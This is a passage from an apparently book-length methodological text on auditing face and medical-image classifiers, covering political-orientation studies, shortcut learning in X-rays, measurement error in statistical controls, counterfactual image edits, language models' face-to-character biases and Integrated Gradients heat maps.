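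Rasmussen and colleagues then correlated each network's score with features that people can name. This is more informative than correlating the features with the label, as Kosinski did in 2021, because the score is the model's output. Candidates with happier expressions had more right-wing scores (correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women). More attractive women also had more right-wing scores (0.11), but the correlation for men was only 0.03 and could easily be chance. Men's facial width-to-height ratio, which the study used as a measure of masculinity, had no clear relationship with the score.

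These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.17 means happiness accounts for about 3% of the variation in the men's scores. The correlations also don't show that the networks used smiles or attractiveness, since a network could respond to something else that happy or attractive candidates have in common. The attractiveness ratings came from another network of the same design, trained on faces that people had rated, so the networks might share some errors.

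The smiling result may not hold for conservatives in general, since research on Americans has found that liberals smile more intensely and genuinely. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that right-wing politicians may have more reason to smile in a campaign picture, because smiling makes people look attractive and attractiveness matters more to conservative candidates. If so, the network has learned how Danish politicians present themselves in campaigns.

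### Political orientation in a laboratory

*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to remove self-presentation. The study used photographs of 591 people, with an average age of 22, recruited at a private American university for a different study. Participants put on a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair and wiped their faces until a fresh wipe came away clean. A headband, ties and pins held back their hair. They sat upright against a plain background with their chin at a right angle to the body and the camera at eye level. They then breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces.

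An assistant who did not know the hypothesis picked the best picture of each person. The VGGFace2 network turned it into 256 numbers, and a linear regression predicted the person's score on a five-question scale of political orientation from those numbers. Each prediction came from a model fitted on the other 590 people. To control for age, gender and ethnicity, Kosinski and colleagues first removed the part of the political scores that those three variables could predict.

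| What predicted political orientation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 |
| The face, after controlling for those three | 0.22 |
| Both together | 0.31 |
| Size of the lower face, white participants only | 0.11 |
| Eye and skin colour, white participants only | 0.02 |
| Expression as measured by Face++, white participants only | 0.00 |

The correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.30, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in political scores. The photographs therefore contain some information about politics that does not come from beards, glasses, makeup or the choice of picture.

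The drop in correlation from 0.38 in the 2021 study (Kosinski and colleagues' conversion of its 72% AUC) to 0.22 in the laboratory does not measure how much self-presentation contributed to the earlier result. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the laboratory figure is lower both because the training sample was much smaller and because self-presentation was removed. But the 2021 study also left out centrists and people who did not know their politics, which makes prediction easier. If scores and politics both followed normal curves, a correlation of 0.22 across everybody would give an AUC of about 66% between the most liberal quarter and the most conservative quarter, close to the 2021 figure of 68% for pairs of American dating-site users of the same age, gender and ethnicity. This estimate is rough because the laboratory sample was mostly liberal. A better test would collect the laboratory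 participants' own profile pictures and run the whole procedure on both sets of images.

The claim that people can make the same judgment is weaker. Kosinski and colleagues report a correlation of 0.21 for human raters, about equal to the algorithm's. They got that figure by averaging the judgments of 11 raters on the 145 photographs with at least that many ratings, and it is the highest of 15 results. The correlation was 0.02 with one rater per photograph and also 0.02 with 13 raters, though only 59 photographs had that many. Averaging 11 raters can multiply a single rater's correlation by at most the square root of 11, about 3.3, which would raise 0.02 to about 0.07. The 0.21 is therefore probably due in large part to chance.

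The regression fitted on laboratory photographs also predicted the party of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians from their official portraits, with a correlation of 0.13. It worked on both smiling and unsmiling faces, and it could not have learned the conventions of official portraits from its training data. This is good evidence that the laboratory result was not specific to the 591 students in the sample. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people's faces because, as Kosinski and colleagues note, liberal and conservative voters may prefer different-looking candidates.

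### What could still explain the laboratory result

In the averaged laboratory faces, liberals had smaller chins, and their noses and lips sat lower. Andrews and colleagues argue that tilting the head forward would produce the same pattern, and they doubt that an average 19-year-old can hold a chin at exactly 90 degrees. They recommend a bite bar, which participants grip with their teeth to keep the head still. Kosinski and colleagues had tried to reduce the effect of pose by averaging each face's numbers with those from its mirror image. This helps when a head is turned or tilted to one side, but not when it is tipped forward, because the mirror image has the same forward tilt.

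It is reasonable to suspect head tilt, but tilt would have to be surprisingly informative to explain the whole correlation between the score and politics. If it were the only link between them, that correlation would equal tilt's correlation with the score multiplied by tilt's correlation with politics. Tilt's correlation with the score can't exceed 1, so its correlation with politics would have to be at least 0.22 to produce the reported 0.22. In the uncontrolled Facebook pictures of 2021, all the head angles together predicted politics with an AUC of 58%, which is a correlation of about 0.14 by the same conversion that turns 72% into 0.38. (Kosinski and colleagues give 0.10.) Tilt would therefore have to predict politics better in a laboratory, where everyone followed the same instructions, than in pictures people chose for themselves. That is possible, especially if the true correlation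 between score and politics is nearer 0.15 than 0.22, but Andrews and colleagues inferred the tilt from averaged faces and a heat map and did not measure it.

Grooming and ancestry remain possible explanations. Wiping the face does not reverse eyebrow plucking, and the eyebrows were among the areas that affected the predictions when Kosinski and colleagues masked the pictures one small square at a time. For the ethnicity control, assistants recorded only whether they saw a person as white. The result was similar among white participants alone, but white Americans of different ancestry may differ slightly in both face and politics. Weight is a less likely explanation, because body mass index did not significantly predict politics after controlling for age and gender among the 274 white participants who reported their height and weight.

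Even if the signal lies in the lasting shape of the face, it need not be inborn. The study's statement for the public refers to "inherent facial characteristics", but its introduction lists several ways the link between face and trait could develop during a person's life. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so, and years of smiling or drinking may leave marks on the skin. Using standard photographs rules out only the cues that the photographer controlled, so it can't show which of these explanations is right.

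### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In a negative control, the auditor trains the same type of model on the same images to predict something the images should not reveal. If this model succeeds, the original classifier's success is weaker evidence that it measures the intended trait.

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from an American study of osteoarthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Hill and colleagues did not think the results were luck, but they wrote that the models were not "uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer hidden within our knees" (quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*).

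Hill and colleagues explain the models' accuracy as shortcut learning. Clinics differ in their X-ray machines and in the markers they put on the film, and their patients may differ in what they eat and drink. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that attempts to remove these differences were only marginally successful, because the models then picked up other patterns. The models could also predict the year of an X-ray. Hill and colleagues caution that a model's ability to learn such a variable doesn't show that it uses the variable when trained for another task.

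Beer is an imperfect negative control, however, because men drink more beer than women on average and usually have larger knees. A radiologist who guessed each patient's sex from bone size could probably beat chance on beer too, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) says the bean task should have been impossible if the model had any real understanding. The networks in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) may have used a similar indirect cue when they predicted a patient's type of health insurance with an AUC of 0.70. They identified sex almost perfectly and did well on age. The insurance network responded to bone edges and joints, which suggests that it was partly estimating age, and age matters because Americans usually qualify for public insurance at 65.

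The best negative control shares the trait's likely confounds but not its supposed mechanism. Random labels like Wu and Zhang's share neither. To test a classifier of political orientation, an auditor could try to predict from people's faces which make of car they drive. That probably depends on age, income and region, as politics does, but nobody thinks it directly affects the shape of the jaw. If faces predicted cars as well as they predicted politics, explaining the political result would not require a special theory about politics and faces. If they did not, the auditor could rule out only the confounds that cars and politics share.

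### Why controlling for a measured cue is not enough

When researchers can't retake the photographs, they often control for a cue statistically. They measure grooming, for example, and ask whether the score still predicts the trait among people with the same grooming. The usual tool is the partial correlation. Let S be the model's score, T the trait and G grooming, with r for the correlation between each pair:

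partial correlation = (r_ST − r_SG × r_TG) / √( (1 − r_SG²)(1 − r_TG²) )

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.30 with the trait, entirely because grooming has a correlation of 0.50 with the score and 0.60 with the trait. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0, so controlling for grooming removes the whole correlation, provided that grooming is measured without error.

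Now suppose an assistant codes grooming from the pictures with a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half the variation in the codes reflects real grooming and the rest is random error. The error multiplies each correlation with grooming by the square root of 0.5, so 0.50 becomes about 0.35 and 0.60 becomes about 0.42. Their product is now 0.15, and the formula gives

(0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.875 × 0.82) ≈ 0.18

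The true value is still zero. In a sample of 1,000 people, 0.18 would be far too large to dismiss as chance, and a researcher would report that the classifier predicts the trait "even after controlling for grooming".

| Reliability of the grooming codes | Partial correlation (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33.

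Larger samples make the error more likely because they make a false remainder easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find a significant effect in a sample of 30,000, a size that many face datasets match or exceed. They assumed that the confound had correlations of only 0.2 with the predictor and the outcome. The rate should be 5%, but it was 25% when the measures had a reliability of 0.8 and 76% when they had a reliability of 0.4.

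An auditor can use the same arithmetic to test whether a cue could account for the whole result. The auditor multiplies the cue's observed correlations with the score and the trait, then divides by the correlation between score and trait. In the example, this gives 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Grooming could therefore account for the whole result if the true reliability of the grooming codes is 0.5 or lower, but not if two assistants code the same pictures and their agreement suggests a reliability of 0.9. The test doesn't cover cues that nobody measured, which need a separate argument.

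In Kosinski's 2021 study, the AUC fell by only 3.5 percentage points on average when he compared people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. But he matched people on ages estimated by Face++, which had a correlation of 0.65 with the ages they reported. If the reported ages were correct, the estimates had a reliability of about 0.42 (0.65 squared). Kosinski repeated the comparison on 27,023 Facebook pictures, using reported ages and genders and an assistant's ethnicity labels, and the AUC was still 71%. That is reassuring about gender and ethnicity but not about age, because the liberals and conservatives in his Facebook sample had the same median age, 27. On the American dating site the medians were 38 and 41, so a better measure of age could have lowered the AUC there, but probably not by much, since three years is a small gap when the middle half of the conservatives ranged from 31 to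 53.

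## Changing one feature of an image and watching the score

Controlling for a cue statistically works only if someone has measured the cue well. An auditor can often avoid this requirement by changing the cue instead. The auditor changes one feature in a copy of a photograph, such as the smile, and runs both versions through the classifier. The altered copy is called a counterfactual image. If the score changes and the smile is the only difference between the images, the classifier uses the smile.

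### Why an edit is better evidence than a correlation

The networks trained on Danish candidates gave happier faces more right-wing scores, but they could have done so without using smiles. Suppose that 80% of smiling candidates and 40% of unsmiling ones had professional lighting in their pictures. If professional lighting adds 0.10 to the score and smiling adds nothing, the smiling candidates will still score 0.04 higher on average (0.10 × (0.80 − 0.40)). If an auditor then adds a smile to every unsmiling picture without changing the lighting, the average score will stay the same, correctly showing that smiling has no effect.

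Write f(x) for the score of picture x, and x′ for the altered copy. Over n pictures, the effect of the edit is

effect = mean of f(altered) − mean of f(original) = (1/n) Σ [ f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) ]

Comparing each picture with its own altered copy cancels out differences between people. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, and the scores of a picture and its copy have a correlation of 0.95. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the effect is about 0.006. Comparing 100 smiling people with 100 different unsmiling people would give a standard error of about 0.028. Averaging scores also avoids a weakness of Leuner's test with altered portraits, which counted only changed labels.

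If changing one feature of an image changes the score, that is direct evidence that the classifier uses the feature. It doesn't show that the feature reflects the trait or matters much to the classifier overall. If a yes/no feature adds e to the score, appears in a share p of pictures and is unrelated to the other features, it contributes e²p(1 − p) to the variance of the scores. Sunglasses that add 0.20 but appear in 1% of pictures contribute about 0.0004. A smile that adds 0.08 but appears in half of them contributes 0.0016, about four times as much.

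### The procedure

1. Choose a feature, and write down which way it should move the score.
2. Make matched pairs from many people's pictures.
3. Check that nothing else changed. Human raters or separate classifiers can compare the pairs for age, sex, lighting and so on. The auditor should also run the originals through the editing software without asking for any change, in case the software leaves traces that affect the score.
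4. Average the difference in score, then repeat the test with an irrelevant edit of about the same size. Swapping random patches served this purpose in the COVID-19 study of letters on X-rays.
5. Show the pairs to people who don't know the hypothesis, and ask them what differs.
6. Have other people rate that feature in fresh, unaltered pictures, and check that their ratings correlate with the classifier's scores.

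The final step is only a correlation, but it shows whether the feature matters in real pictures as well as in edited ones.

An auditor who has no particular feature in mind can use software to alter each picture until the score rises or falls, then have people try to name what changed. This can reveal features that nobody had suspected, but the result depends heavily on the software and on who does the naming.

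### Language models and competent-looking faces

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested whether language models that accept images judge character from faces, as people do. They used artificial faces from earlier research, in which psychologists had collected ratings of many faces, worked out which combinations of shape and texture made a face look competent or trustworthy, and then morphed base faces to have more or less of each combination. Lehr and colleagues paired versions of the same base face that lay 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on these combinations.

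The researchers ran 13 experiments totaling 7,999 trials. Seven experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two each used OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the basic experiment, the researchers showed the model two versions of a face, varying which came first. They asked it to pick the more competent one in half the trials and the more incompetent one in the other half. In another experiment, they asked the model which person to hire as a university president, whose startup to invest in, or who should manage their retirement savings. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that human impressions would predict. Guessing would give 50%.

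| Model and question | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competence | 87.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, competence | 94.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, competence | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, competence | 89.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o, decisions | 75.2% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5, decisions | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 91.1% |
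| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, decisions | 87.0% | 88.3% | 96.1% | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, decisions | 89.4% | 100% | 98.9% | 69.5% |

These rates convert into the effect defined above. Let f be 1 if the model treats a face as the more competent one and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the expected answer in a share p of trials, the effect is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. GPT-4o's rates of 98% and 70% therefore correspond to effects of 0.96 and 0.40.

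The three newer models were at least as biased as GPT-4o on competence, and clearly more biased when they advised on decisions. GPT-4o's advice predicted human impressions no better than chance when the faces were 2 standard deviations apart, while GPT-5 favoured the more competent-looking face 91% of the time. All three companies had released other models by the time the study appeared, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

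The remaining experiments tested GPT-4o on other questions. It picked the more trustworthy-looking face as more trustworthy in 73% of trials. The rate ranged from 97% for the most distant pairs to 53%, about chance, for the closest. It did about equally well on related traits such as "smart", "lazy", "sincere" and "selfish". When Lehr and colleagues asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, GPT-4o chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69% of the time. They had dropped the questions it refused to answer, so this figure doesn't show how willing the model is to make such accusations in general.

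One experiment used photographs of rhesus monkeys that people had rated as "nice" or "mean". GPT-4o picked the nice-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials, which Lehr and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned a general idea of a trustworthy face. This evidence is weaker than the rest. The photographs showed different monkeys, which could differ in many ways, so the experiment was not an intervention. There were also only ten photographs, so if GPT-4o picked one of the five nice monkeys unusually often, that would affect 30 trials. But the reported probability of a chance result (0.0001) was calculated as if all 150 trials were independent.

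The main experiments show that the models reproduce human impressions, but they can't show that the models detect character. Each pair consists of two versions of one artificial face, so there is no fact about which is more competent. The "expected" answer comes entirely from people's ratings, and a model that scores 100% has matched those ratings. Even if the base face had belonged to a real person, morphing the photograph would not have changed that person's abilities.

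The experiments didn't measure real competence, so they don't show that such impressions are wrong about real people. Lehr and colleagues base that claim on earlier research, which they summarise as finding that judgments from faces have little or no basis in reality.

They also suggest that the models exaggerate the human bias. They estimate that people would choose the more competent-looking face in 63% of the same trials, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated faces on a nine-point scale, the degree of morphing explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, but less than 4% of the variation in people's. However, the human ratings came from many people, who disagree with one another, while GPT-4o's came from asking one model about each face 50 times. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's greater consistency could explain part of the gap. Comparing the model with the average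 human rating of each face would remove much of this difference. Their prompts told the models to rely on instinct when uncertain, which an employer would be unlikely to do.

### What people saw in the mug shots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, started with a network's score and looked for what produced it. They trained the network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial. Because the label was the judge's decision, the network modelled judges' behaviour, not defendants' character. Its AUC was only 0.625, but it still captured a large part of what anyone could predict about the decisions. Known factors, including age, sex, race, skin tone and how trustworthy or dominant a face looked, explained just 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

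To find out what else the model used, Ludwig and Mullainathan needed pairs of faces that looked nearly the same but got different predictions. Two real mug shots differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the prediction. Changing a mug shot's pixels directly to raise the score soon produces an image that doesn't look like a face. They therefore trained a generator to make realistic mug shots, using a second network that tried to tell its pictures from real ones. They then varied the generated faces, staying within the range the generator could produce, to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. In one example, the prediction went from 13% to 41%.

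They first tested the method on age, where they knew the right answer. People who saw pairs of faces morphed by predicted age learned to pick the older one 98% of the time, and 82% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Next, 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces, morphed to differ in the predicted chance of jail, and guessed which defendant was more likely to be detained. They started close to chance, but after feedback on 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. People who had practised on real mug shots were right 51% of the time. Nearly 40% of the 54 said the faces differed in how well-groomed they were. Ludwig and Mullainathan then retrained the network on pairs of defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, made new morphs and showed them to another 52 people. This time about 22% of the comments described how full or heavy the face was.

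A separate group of 343 people rated real mug shots for both features, without seeing any morphs.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the network's predictions that the feature explains alone | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Change in the predicted chance of jail per standard deviation | −1.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Gap in actual jailing rates between the top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

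Better-groomed and heavier-faced defendants were less likely to go to jail. For comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 percentage points. The features therefore matter in real cases, but together they account for only about 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. Adding all the known factors raises this to 27%. Some of the remaining variation may be noise that has nothing to do with judges.

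Noisy ratings are not the main reason for the low figures. Two people's grooming ratings of the same mug shots correlated at only 0.14, but each picture in this comparison had about 11 ratings. If r is the correlation between two people's ratings, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is about 0.64 here. Dividing 2.5% by 0.64 to correct for the noise gives about 4%, so even perfect ratings of grooming would explain little.

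The name "well-groomed" may also be too broad, since the morphs may have changed mainly facial hair. The words people used most often included "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy", and three research assistants grouped such words into broader categories. An auditor could check by editing only the beard, then only the tidiness of the hair, and running each version through the network.

To test whether the features could influence people, Ludwig and Mullainathan morphed artificial faces to look more or less groomed or heavy, attached random criminal records to them, and asked online participants whom they would detain. Participants were more likely to choose the less groomed and less heavy faces. This is good evidence that appearance can affect such decisions, though the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

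### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Medical images are a good test of the backwards method because doctors can name features that most people would miss. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. DeGrave also led the COVID-19 shortcut study.

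For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to turn a picture into two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one it would call malignant. Comparing these versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because any general distortion from the generator should affect both. The researchers also changed an earlier technique so that it penalised edits that had no effect on the score. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which version looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words.

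The dermatologists noted changes in the mark's darkness more often than any other difference. Most of the classifiers treated darker marks as more dangerous, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm when it analysed close-up images from a skin microscope, a type of image it was not trained on. Some classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole picture, none of which dermatologists normally use to recognise melanoma.

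The pink tint allowed a cleaner test because software can shift a photograph's colour by an exact amount without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues did this to 20,260 real images. The classifier DeepDerm scored the pinker versions as more benign, with its average output falling by as much as 0.17, while Scanoma, one of the apps, scored them as more malignant. Both results agreed with what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, but it confirms the effect of only one feature. No comparable tool could add an irregular pattern of pigment to a mark without changing anything else.

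A classifier was not accurate just because it used the same features as experts. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

The method's main weakness is that features change together. Suppose an auditor's software adds a smile but also brightens a quarter of the pictures. In the earlier example, where lighting adds 0.10 and smiling adds nothing, the average score would rise by 0.025, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses smiles. In general, if smiling adds a to the score and lighting adds b, and the software changes the lighting by an average of δ, the measured effect is

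a + b × δ

The pairs are then confounded in much the same way as the original photographs, except that the software has created the confound.

In DeGrave and colleagues' generated images, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the mark, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generator might have been imitating darker-skinned patients, dimmer lighting or different camera settings, and it's impossible to tell which from the images. Any of these could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin, but what a developer should fix depends on which it was. Similarly, Lehr and colleagues' more competent-looking faces also look more masculine, so their models may have responded partly to apparent gender.

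Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used a generator to add a disease to chest X-rays of healthy patients, then checked whether four diagnostic models became more likely to report other diseases as well. All four did, even though radiologists judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic and, for the six diseases used in the test, found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases.

However, the generator also added an enlarged heart to 92% of the X-rays that were supposed to show only fluid in the lungs, and to between 35% and 50% of those for each of the other diseases. Suppose a model detects enlarged hearts perfectly, and the generator adds one to 40% of the images in which it was asked to add pneumonia. The model's average score for an enlarged heart will rise from 0 to 0.40. The model has made no mistake, but the rise looks like a shortcut from pneumonia to heart disease.

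An unintended enlarged heart can't fully explain the results, because a model that raised its hernia score in response to one would still be using a shortcut, though not the one being tested. But Cooke and colleagues compared real X-rays with generated ones, and if the models responded to faint traces of the generator, their scores could rise for many diseases at once. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that changes invisible to people might have affected the test. Their retraining experiment provides some reassurance. A model trained on both real and edited X-rays did better on real X-rays from outside its training data for five of six diseases, so it had learned something useful from the edits.

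In a newer study, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measure these side effects directly. They run a generator with no change requested and measure how far the image drifts. They also make a change, reverse it, and compare the result with the original. Finally, they use separate classifiers to check that the requested feature changed and the others didn't. When their generator changed the apparent direction from which an X-ray was taken, these classifiers recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original status for fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Three rival generators scored between 71% and 76% on the fluid measure, so part of the shortfall may come from mistakes by the checking classifier. An auditor can estimate that part by running the same classifier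 on unaltered X-rays.

Generators can also insert stereotypes. If an auditor asks for "a more extraverted version" of a face, the software may add a smile, makeup and brighter lighting because these often appear with the word in its training data. A change in the classifier's score would then show that it responds to some part of the stereotype. The image models that redrew faces to "look gay" in Datta and colleagues' study would be useless for testing whether a classifier detects sexual orientation. The request should name a visible feature, such as raised corners of the mouth, instead of the trait.

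### Changes that nobody can name

An edit can be too small for an auditor to interpret. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) presents a method that changes a classifier's answer with far smaller alterations than generators make, but researchers have yet to test whether doctors find the resulting images useful. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a classifier can change its answer because of patterns people can't see. An edit to such patterns may be a valid intervention even if the auditor can't name the feature that changed.

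A generator that makes only realistic images avoids many of these invisible changes, but it can't reveal a feature that it is unable to draw. A realistic edit may also change more than one feature. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images of the retina from real ones. That is a sign of good image quality, but it doesn't show that each image differed from its original in only one feature.

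Human descriptions also leave things out, because people tend to describe what they already have words for. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists write down anything they noticed, but still warn that human biases could hide patterns peculiar to AI. They also note that how often experts mention a feature doesn't measure how much it affects the score. Experts might overlook a slight change in colour that moves the score a great deal and mention an obvious change in hair that hardly affects it.

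An auditor can measure this blind spot by mixing in image pairs with known changes, such as a small shift in colour or a slightly lower camera, and counting how often people spot them. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran a check of this kind with age, but age is easy to see and name. A harder test would use changes as subtle as the ones the auditor hopes to find.

Even a correctly named feature may have several possible causes. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review, describes how Lang and colleagues trained a generator to find the visual features behind classifiers' predictions from eye photographs and chest X-rays. It notes that the method was not designed to infer causes, and that social and cultural factors could complicate the results. If a classifier's score for a disease changes when the generator adds eye makeup, the classifier uses makeup. Edited images cannot show whether makeup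 is linked to the disease through age, sex or the choice of patients; that requires medical data.

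## What heat maps can and cannot show about a classifier's reasons

An auditor who doesn't yet know which feature to edit often starts with a heat map, a copy of the picture in which colour marks the parts that contributed most to the score. The underlying technique, attribution, assigns each part of an input a share of the model's output. Heat maps are easy to make and look convincing, so designers of trait classifiers like to offer them as evidence. Kosinski and Wang, for example, cited them to argue that their classifier used the face and not the background. A heat map can support a claim about where in the picture a score comes from, but a claim about what the classifier measures there needs other evidence.

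### How Integrated Gradients divides up a score

One of the most widely used attribution methods is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the picture with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. For images, this is usually a plain black picture. The method fades the baseline into the real picture in small steps and measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way:

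attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the score, xᵢ is the pixel's value in the picture and xᵢ′ is its value in the baseline. The number α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the picture). The fraction inside the integral is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when only pixel i changes, and the integral is the average gradient over the fade from baseline to picture. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral. The pixels' attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

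A classifier with only two inputs is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose it scores portraits by how much the person smiles, s, and how bright the picture is, b, both from 0 to 1:

F = 0.2s + 0.6sb

A bright portrait with a full smile (s = 1, b = 1) scores 0.8, and the baseline (s = 0, b = 0) scores 0. At each point in the fade, s and b both equal α. The gradient for the smile is 0.2 + 0.6b, which averages 0.5 over the fade. The gradient for brightness is 0.6s, which averages 0.3. Both inputs moved by 1, so the smile gets 0.5 and brightness gets 0.3. These add up to 0.8, the difference between the two scores.

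A different baseline, an equally bright portrait without a smile (s = 0, b = 1), also scores 0, but now the smile gets the full 0.8 and brightness gets nothing, because brightness is the same in both pictures. Yet darkening the real portrait completely would lower its score from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 0.6, and neither baseline attributes 0.6 to brightness. Integrated Gradients divides the difference in score between two pictures among their features, which is different from changing one feature and measuring the effect.

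A black baseline also makes xᵢ − xᵢ′ zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black glasses frame get no attribution, no matter how much the glasses affect the score.

Even with an agreed baseline, analysts can defensibly divide the credit among the inputs in several ways. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, while an older rule from economics gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argue that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions. But even a correct uniqueness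 proof shows only that the method follows from its axioms, so an auditor still has to ask whether those axioms suit the question.

### From a bright jaw to a claim about jaw shape

A heat map shows, at best, which pixels contributed to a classifier's score. If the jaw is the brightest part of the map, the designers may conclude that the classifier measures jaw shape, but stubble, makeup, a shadow, a smile and a low camera angle all change the same pixels. A classifier that responds to jaw width and one that responds to stubble could produce very similar maps. Editing the stubble out of a copy of each picture would distinguish the two classifiers, because only the second one's score should change.

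Some features have no single location. Raising the camera changes the proportions of the whole face, so the heat map for a classifier that responds to camera height may highlight patches on the forehead, nose and chin. A reader could easily mistake these for three separate facial features. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address how features interact or what logic a network uses.

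### Hair, skin and the word "gay"

Datta and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about hair. They started with 1,002 artificial faces and asked an OpenAI model and a Google model to make each person look gay or straight, combined with one of four racial or ethnic identities. They asked for no flags, symbols or additional people. The models produced about 14,000 images but refused some requests, and most of the refusals came from OpenAI's model.

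The researchers first used a separability test to check whether the "gay" and "straight" images differed at all. If two sets of images come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart should do no better than guessing on new images. The researchers split each set in half to also compare "gay" images with other "gay" images and "straight" with "straight". They trained two types of network for each comparison.

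| Comparison | Google's images | OpenAI's images |
|---|---|---|
| "Straight" and "straight" | 50–52% | 51% |
| "Gay" and "gay" | 50–53% | 50–52% |
| "Gay" and "straight" | 83–84% | 87–88% |

The first two rows are a control that makes it unlikely that a flaw in the training or testing produced the high accuracy in the third. But the test doesn't show how the two groups of images differ. When Datta and colleagues asked for images of people with and without a criminal record, a network separated OpenAI's images with 97% accuracy. They then looked at the images and found police placards and mugshot backgrounds. After they banned these in the request, accuracy fell to 86%. Backgrounds matter much less in the experiment on sexual orientation, where the networks still reached 85% on images cropped to the face.

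To find out which parts of the face mattered, they trained another classifier, a linear model on embeddings from CLIP. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with captions. They applied Integrated Gradients to the classifier, used face-parsing software to identify eight regions, and added up the attributions within each. The eight regions' shares sum to 1. The table gives three of these shares, with images grouped by the gender that a program assigned to each face.

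| Images | Hair | Skin | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, "gay" | 0.487 | 0.354 | 0.007 |
| Female, "straight" | 0.485 | 0.367 | 0.006 |
| Male, "gay" | 0.272 | 0.521 | 0.005 |
| Male, "straight" | 0.220 | 0.584 | 0.005 |

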